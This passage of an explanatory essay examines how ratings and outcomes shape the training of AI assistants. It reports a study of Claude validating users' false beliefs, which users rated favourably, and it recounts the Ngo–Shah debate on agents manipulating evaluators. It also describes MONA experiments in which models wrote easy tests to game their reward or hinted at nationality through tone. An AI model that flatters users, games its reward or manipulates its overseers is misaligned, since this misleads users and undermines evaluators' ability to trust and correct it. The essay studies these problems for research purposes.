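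Other harms are serious but rare, so they hardly affect an average. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched for such harms in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week of December 2025. To keep the conversations private, they used an AI model to identify exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, Claude might agree that a user's neighbours were spying on them, declare a user's partner "toxic" or write every message that a user sent to a love interest.

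Severe cases were uncommon. The most frequent, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076 per cent). But about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind.

Sharma and colleagues analysed a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with at least a moderate potential to distort beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. This was true of all three kinds of distortion and consistent across topics.

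Some users revealed later in the conversation what had happened next. In 0.048 per cent of the 1.5 million conversations, or about 720, the researchers found signs that a user had adopted a false belief and, in some cases, acted on it. Some had cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or prepared public announcements. In a further 0.018 per cent, or about 270, users had acted in ways that didn't reflect their own values, typically by sending a message drafted by Claude that they later regretted. These figures are probably underestimates, since most people don't return to a chat to report what they did.

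Rated conversations in which users had adopted a false belief still received more approval than average, while those in which users had acted against their values received much less. The second result is partly true by definition, because the researchers often identified such cases by the user's expressions of regret. Even so, it resembles the change in the shoppers' ratings after they learned the truth about their purchases. But users who still believed the false story had seen nothing to make them lower their ratings, a problem that also affects hindsight ratings.

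These data are observational. Users chose what to talk about and whether to rate the conversation, and people who want to hear that they are right may give high ratings whatever the assistant does. Sharma and colleagues couldn't see how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. Each rating also covered a whole conversation, so a user may have approved of something other than the risky part.

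Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model, also called a reward model, favours the risky replies that users seem to like. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. They then selected the answers that scored highest with a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. If the model favoured risky replies, their share would have risen as the number of answers to choose from grew. The share hardly changed in either direction, so the preference model neither encouraged the problem much nor corrected it. Training directly on users' clicks, as OpenAI partly did with the GPT-4o update, may give a worse result.

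An informed rater can recognise many of these exchanges from the text alone, since confirming a persecution story is a visible fault. More than 95 per cent of the AI classifier's verdicts were within one level of a person's. That test is lenient on a four-level scale, because random guessing would pass about 63 per cent of the time if all levels were equally common. The agreement also shows only that the classifier and people judge the risk similarly. Researchers would have to follow the users to learn how often a risky conversation leads to harm, and raters still don't have that figure.

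### A cost that a vote leaves out

Raters can also foresee an effect but have no way to express it. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, November 2026) examined what happens when chatbots answer slowly. It used data from compar:IA, a French government website where visitors put a question to two anonymous AI models and vote for the better answer. Slow answers are often longer or concern harder questions. To separate the effect of delay from these differences, the researchers relied on congestion at the companies that ran the models, which slowed answers for reasons unrelated to their content.

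Across 324,029 conversations, slower answers had no detectable effect on the vote, but each doubling of the wait reduced the chance that a visitor asked a second question by 1.3 percentage points. Normally 22 to 23 per cent of visitors asked one, so in every 1,000 visitors, a doubled wait stopped about 13 of the roughly 225 who would have continued. Most of the drop came from the slowest fifth of waits. Chen and colleagues also found a drop across 4.4 million ChatGPT replies.

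The way an answer appeared affected how people voted. The website sometimes showed a stored answer all at once instead of gradually. The same text won 57 per cent of its decisive votes when it appeared gradually and only 29 per cent when it appeared at once, and voters more often called the instant version superficial or incorrect. Votes could reflect this difference because the two answers on the screen had arrived in different ways. When a delay affects both answers, voters can't express their irritation by choosing between them.

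This was the easiest of these results to predict. For decades, researchers have linked slow computers to lower satisfaction and less use, and any visitor could have said they disliked waiting. The vote didn't capture this because visitors chose only which answer was better. A score for each conversation might have recorded the annoyance, and counting how many people asked another question would have too.

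That count also has a weakness, because it measures use rather than benefit. A lost question about a tax form may cost someone money. But the people in the four-week trial who wanted their chatbot more while liking it less would also have asked plenty of further questions, and training an assistant to maximise such questions would reward that pattern.

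## Is it better to wait for the outcome?

If a rating of one exchange misses so much, developers could wait for the outcome instead. They could ask a user about a tax tip in spring, once the tax office has ruled on the claim, and train the assistant on the answer. But this delays the feedback, and the assistant may influence what people see in the meantime. Even a known outcome can be poor evidence of whether the advice was good.

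### Ngo and Shah on looking instead of predicting

The AI safety researchers Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah debated this choice in 2020. They were discussing future AI agents that act over many steps, but much of the argument applies to chatbots too. Ngo criticised using approval feedback alone, which requires an evaluator to predict each action's consequences.

Ngo objected that prediction makes the evaluator's job much harder. AlphaGo's programmers needed only a rule for deciding who had won. To score each move on its merits, they would first have had to understand the game at AlphaGo's level, which he thought would have delayed the program by years or decades. The same difficulty arises when an agent sends an email. An evaluator who gives approval has to judge the email immediately, while one who can wait may give no score at first and reward the agent when the reply arrives.

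Ngo argued that to approve of an action, an evaluator predicts its results and then judges how good they would be. The evaluator could instead wait for the results and judge those.

Shah replied that somebody has to predict the consequences, because nobody can wait 100 years to score an action. He preferred to have people predict them, perhaps with help from AI, because we can't trust an agent to choose what we consider good. Ngo accepted that plans lasting years or decades need forecasts. Their disagreement therefore mattered most for consequences that appear within minutes, weeks or months, which include many of the effects of a chatbot's advice.

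Ngo also argued that approval and ordinary reward are closer than they look, because a formula converts one into the other. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in situation s, and let s′ be the situation that follows. The matching reward is

R = M(s, a) − γ × (highest approval available in s′)

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose γ is 0.9, and an evaluator gives a clarifying question 4.5 points because it allows an answer worth 5 points on the next turn. The matching reward for the question is 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0, and the answer, which ends the conversation, gets the full 5. An agent that adds up these rewards values the question at 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, just as the evaluator did. Since both kinds of training favour the same behaviour, Ngo saw no clear reason to expect approval to be safer.

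Shah agreed that approval and reward are equivalent when the feedback is perfect, but people make mistakes. He argued that a small error in a reward can make a catastrophic plan worthwhile, while a small error in approval is unlikely to. His example was a boat-racing program that circled instead of finishing the race. A person scoring each action, he said, would not have approved of the circling. Shah conceded that a person giving rewards would probably have prevented it too, but he thought people are better at giving approval than rewards. Knox and Stone's first experiments on the discount factor partly support this, because robots that added up their trainers' praise did worse than robots that used only the latest signal.

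He also suggested a compromise, in which the evaluator watches the whole sequence of actions and then approves or disapproves of each one. Ngo answered that this gives up the protection approval was supposed to provide. If an agent's first ten actions mislead the evaluator into thinking the resulting situation is wonderful, the evaluator will look back and approve of all ten, and training will strengthen the whole scheme. Similarly, an assistant could recommend a bad investment and then reassure the user about it for a month before the user gives a rating. Shah accepted that an evaluator who fears manipulation over a certain number of steps shouldn't wait that long before judging.

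Ngo doubted that pure forecasts would prevent manipulation either. He imagined an AI that writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the evaluator has to predict the rest of the book, but an accurate prediction would include the propaganda, which might persuade the evaluator. An evaluator who couldn't predict the book in that much detail would be safe from the propaganda but would also struggle to recognise the opening of a good novel.

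By the end, they agreed that their main disagreement was about whether people can approve of an action without estimating its consequences. Shah thought people mostly follow habits and rules of thumb. For example, most of us reject killing one person to save five with their organs, and he doubted that we reach that judgment by comparing outcomes. If he is right, a rater can mark down a manipulative reply because it is manipulative, without predicting its effects. But Shah accepted that an evaluator training an agent more intelligent than themselves would probably have to focus on consequences.

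### MONA, a test of training on forecasts

Shah later became the senior author of the paper on MONA, the Google DeepMind method that trains agents on an overseer's forecasts. In one of the paper's experiments, Farquhar and colleagues had an AI model write ten tests for a program and then the program itself. The model earned reward for writing correct tests, and more reward if its program passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy. Its reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of demanding tests.

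MONA used the same rewards but trained each step only on its own score, so the model gained nothing in the first step by making the second one easier. The model earned less reward but wrote better programs. The experiment was somewhat artificial, because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer so that training would have something to improve.

The method's drawback is the lower reward. This did no harm here because the reward was misleading, but when a reward measures the right thing, a lower reward means a worse result. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems.

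The researchers also tested a version that looked ahead to outcomes. A model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and a fixed copy of the model then decided on the loans. When the researchers scored each summary by the quality of the copy's decision, the model learned to hint at nationality through the summary's tone. Ngo had predicted this kind of problem for evaluators who look at later states. But the researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70 per cent of the time. Their measure of a good outcome therefore rewarded discrimination, and a better measure would have given the model less incentive to reveal nationality.

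### Good decisions with bad results

Outcomes can also mislead an evaluator when nobody is manipulating anything. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students a description of a 55-year-old man with chest pain. An operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. His doctor decided to operate. The students rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). They gave it 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died.

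The doctor and the students both knew the risk, so the death was not new evidence about the quality of the decision, but the students still rated the decision lower when the patient died. Baron and Hershey call this outcome bias. They found an average gap of 0.70 points across seven pairs of cases, even though each student judged both versions and many remembered their earlier answers.

In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart-surgery cases with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The gap between ratings after good and bad outcomes was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, depending on whether the doctor or the patient had made the decision. The gap was still 0.64 among people who said the outcome should not count, so telling raters to ignore luck may not be enough.

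More ratings don't always remove this bias. Suppose two kinds of investment advice are equally good. One fails 5 per cent of the time, and the other fails 40 per cent of the time but earns more when it succeeds. If raters deduct 0.9 points after every failure, the average deduction is 0.045 points for the first kind and 0.36 for the second. Unless raters also give extra credit for the larger gains, training will make the assistant too cautious.

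Sometimes it is fair to judge a decision by its outcome. Baron and Hershey explain that an outcome is useful evidence when the decision-maker knew things that the judge does not, especially if the decision-maker has a reason to deceive the judge. Only the chatbot could see the product data, so the television shopper had good reason to lower the rating.

People can also learn the odds from outcomes. Baron and Hershey compare this to drawing cards from a deck. If you don't know how many of the cards are red, you learn something from each draw, but if you know that it is an ordinary deck, you learn nothing. Developers can likewise use outcomes to learn how often a kind of advice works, but that can take more than a thousand cases, and one user's result is only weak evidence about a single reply.

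Even thousands of outcomes can make the worse advice look better if different kinds of people receive different advice, a problem called confounding. Suppose an assistant tells most seriously ill users to see a doctor and most mildly ill users to rest.

| Advice | Seriously ill users who recover | Mildly ill users who recover | All users who recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| See a doctor | 60% of 80 | 95% of 20 | 67% of 100 |
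| Rest at home | 40% of 20 | 90% of 80 | 80% of 100 |

Seeing a doctor is better for both groups, but users advised to see one recover less often overall because more of them were already seriously ill. An assistant trained on the overall recovery rates in the last column would learn to advise sick people to stay home. Developers can avoid this by randomly choosing which of two replies a user gets, but they can justify this only when both replies seem reasonable.

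### Users who never find out

The simplest way to collect outcomes is to ask users how things went, but users don't always know. Sharma and colleagues found Claude users who had acted on false beliefs that the assistant supported, including some who had moved house or confronted supposed conspirators. In one group of about 50 cases, the consequences included financial losses, damaged relationships and legal trouble. Most of these users still held the belief and expressed no regret.

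The false belief may have shaped how they understood the consequences of their actions. A man who thinks his family is spying on him may take their anger as further proof. If developers asked him about the assistant a month later, he might still rate it highly.

Few people return to a chat to report a mistake, so the share who never discover it may be smaller than it appears. A follow-up survey would reach some of the people who had discovered the mistake, but those who had not would still express approval.

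### Programmers who felt faster

People without any such delusion can also misjudge what has just happened to them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this that the research organisation METR ran with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed 246 tasks from their own projects and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers recorded how long each task took and, after the study, estimated how much AI had helped.

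| | Effect of AI on working time | Time for a task that takes 60 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast before the work | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| Estimate after the study | 20% less | 48 minutes |
| Recorded times | 19% more | 71 minutes |

The programmers' forecast was wrong by 43 percentage points, and after dozens of hours of experience they had corrected only 4 of those points. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate. Economists predicted that AI would reduce working time by 39 per cent, and machine-learning experts predicted 38 per cent.

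The recorded times also came from the programmers, but they only had to report how long a task had taken. To estimate the effect of AI, they had to compare that time with how long the same task would have taken without it, which they never saw. Their forecasts for individual tasks were fairly good, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times, but they were wrong about how much AI helped.

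Users who look back on a chatbot's advice have the same problem. They may know how a job application went, but not how it would have gone with different advice. A hindsight rating measures how satisfied a user is with the outcome, but developers need a comparison group to learn how much of that outcome came from the advice. In the television example, the shopper didn't need a comparison group, because the product data showed that no set had the required feature.

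Some of the programmers said that working with AI took less effort, so part of the programmers' error may have come from mistaking easier work for faster work. Becker and colleagues found no clear evidence either way on whether people traded speed for ease.

The slowdown applied to AI tools from early 2025 and to people who already knew their large, complicated projects very well. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second trial, which METR began in August 2025. Ten programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18 per cent less time with AI, and 47 new ones took an estimated 4 per cent less. The uncertainty range for each estimate included a slowdown of 9 per cent.

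The researchers considered these figures unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks that they didn't want to do without it. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. The trial therefore probably missed the tasks on which AI helped most and underestimated the gain. Some participants also found it hard to record their time because they worked on something else while an AI agent was running.

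Measured outcomes can mislead when people choose which cases enter the data. A survey of chatbot users would have this weakness if users who were pleased with the advice were more likely to respond. Random assignment doesn't prevent the bias that can arise when people drop out afterwards.

More recent evidence points to large gains, at least inside AI companies. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR investigated Anthropic and found AI capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research.

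The wording of a question also affects what people report. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. The median answers to questions about the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times, perhaps because people use AI for extra tasks that matter less. Seven people answered ten times or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could inspect the published work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

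Even an accurate measurement can be taken too early to show the final outcome. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* describes a study by Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University, who found that developers produced 30 per cent more code with AI but did not complete significantly more software. The average review grew from about 7 days to 10.5. A company that measured only lines of code would have seen a large benefit and missed that the number of finished products had not clearly changed.

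### Correcting raters with a sample of outcomes

Developers don't have to choose between rating every conversation and following up every user. They can rate many conversations, find out what happened in a random sample, and use the sample to correct the rest. A simple version is

corrected average = average rating + average of (outcome − rating) in the sample

Suppose raters give 10,000 conversations an average of 7.0 on a ten-point scale. Developers then follow up another 400 conversations scored by the same raters and find that the outcomes average 0.6 points lower than the ratings, so the corrected average for the 10,000 is 6.4.

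This can be much more precise than using the outcomes alone. Suppose outcomes have a standard deviation of 2 points, ratings 1.5, and the difference between them 1.2. The standard error, a measure of how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance, is then

400 outcomes alone: 2 / √400 = 0.10

outcomes and ratings together: √(1.5² / 10,000 + 1.2² / 400) ≈ 0.06

Without the ratings, developers would need about 1,050 outcomes to get an equally precise estimate. The ratings help only if the raters have some foresight. If ratings and outcomes were unrelated, the difference between them would have a standard deviation of 2.5, and the combined estimate would have a standard error of about 0.13, which is larger than the standard error from using the outcomes alone.

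Taking 0.6 points off every rating wouldn't change the ranking of the responses, so developers need separate corrections for different kinds of response. If raters give flattering replies 7.5 and blunt ones 6.5, but the sampled outcomes average 5.5 and 6.6, correcting each kind separately reverses their order. Developers can also use the sampled outcomes to decide which raters to give more weight, and raters who see the results may improve.

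A surrogate index extends this idea by combining a rating with other early signs. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang set out the method in 2019. Suppose developers want to know whether a new version of an assistant solves more users' problems for at least six months. They would proceed as follows:

1. Take past conversations for which they know both the early signs and the result after six months.
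2. Fit a formula that predicts the result from the early signs.
3. Assign new users at random to the old or the new version, and record their early signs for two weeks.
4. Use the formula to predict each user's result, and compare the averages for the two versions.

The formula might give every user a 20 per cent chance of a lasting solution, add 10 points for a high rating and 40 points if the user acts on the advice within two weeks, and take off 20 points if the user asks the same question again. With invented figures, the comparison could look like this:

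| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Users who give a high rating | 60% | 80% |
| Users who act on the advice | 40% | 35% |
| Users who ask again | 20% | 25% |
| Predicted lasting solutions | 38% | 37% |

The new version is much more popular, but fewer people act on its advice, so the index predicts slightly worse results. This prediction is right only if the early signs capture the whole effect of the change and still relate to the results as they did before.

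Athey and her colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. They found that employment during the first year and a half would have been enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35 per cent smaller than those from waiting for the nine-year outcomes. They could check this because they had all nine years of data.

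Raters can also use one other person's outcome as a forecast. In a speed-dating study by Gilbert and his colleagues, another woman's report was a better guide than the man's photo and profile. According to Time, that report was just a number from 1 to 100. According to Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010), such reports improved accuracy by 30 to 60 per cent, though independent judges had expected the profile to work better.

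Developers could similarly show raters how an earlier user fared with the same advice. But relying on a single report is riskier for advice than for a date. The women were all students who met the same few men under the same conditions, while a tax deduction that helped a self-employed designer may cost an employee money. A report of one failure could also cause outcome bias, so raters should see results from several users in similar circumstances.

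### When the correction goes out of date

Each correction describes how ratings and outcomes were related at one time. Developers need to renew it when the users, the rating question or the world changes, for example after a new tax law. They also need to renew it when they update the assistant, particularly if they trained the new version on the corrected ratings, because training favours whatever the correction still overrates. If the correction penalises open flattery, the assistant may learn a subtler kind that was not in the sample.

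A small sample from each new version can show whether the old correction still works. If it does, the corrected ratings should equal the outcomes on average. With a standard deviation of 1.2 points for the remaining errors, the usual statistical standards require

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.2² / 0.3² ≈ 125

follow-ups to detect an average error of 0.3 points. Detecting an error of 0.1 points takes about 1,130. Developers need a sample of this size for every kind of response they want to check, since errors in opposite directions can cancel in the overall average.

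A company can pay for follow-ups more easily than it can find time to wait for their results. If an outcome takes six months to appear and the company releases a new version of the assistant every two months, the results will arrive three versions later. Developers can make a provisional correction using results from the first few weeks, then check it against the six-month results. For advice that could do serious harm, they may have to delay the release instead.

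A correction based on past outcomes partly answers both Ngo and Shah. Somebody looks at what happened, as Ngo wanted, but the score for each new reply is still a forecast, so a reply can't earn reward by influencing its own follow-up. This protection is incomplete because the outcomes come from earlier versions of the same assistant. If one of those versions persuaded users that its bad advice had worked, correcting raters with those users' reports would teach them to approve of similar replies. Developers should prefer outcomes that the assistant can't influence. For example, the tax office's ruling is a better basis for a correction than the user's account of it, especially if the user asked the same assistant to explain the letter.
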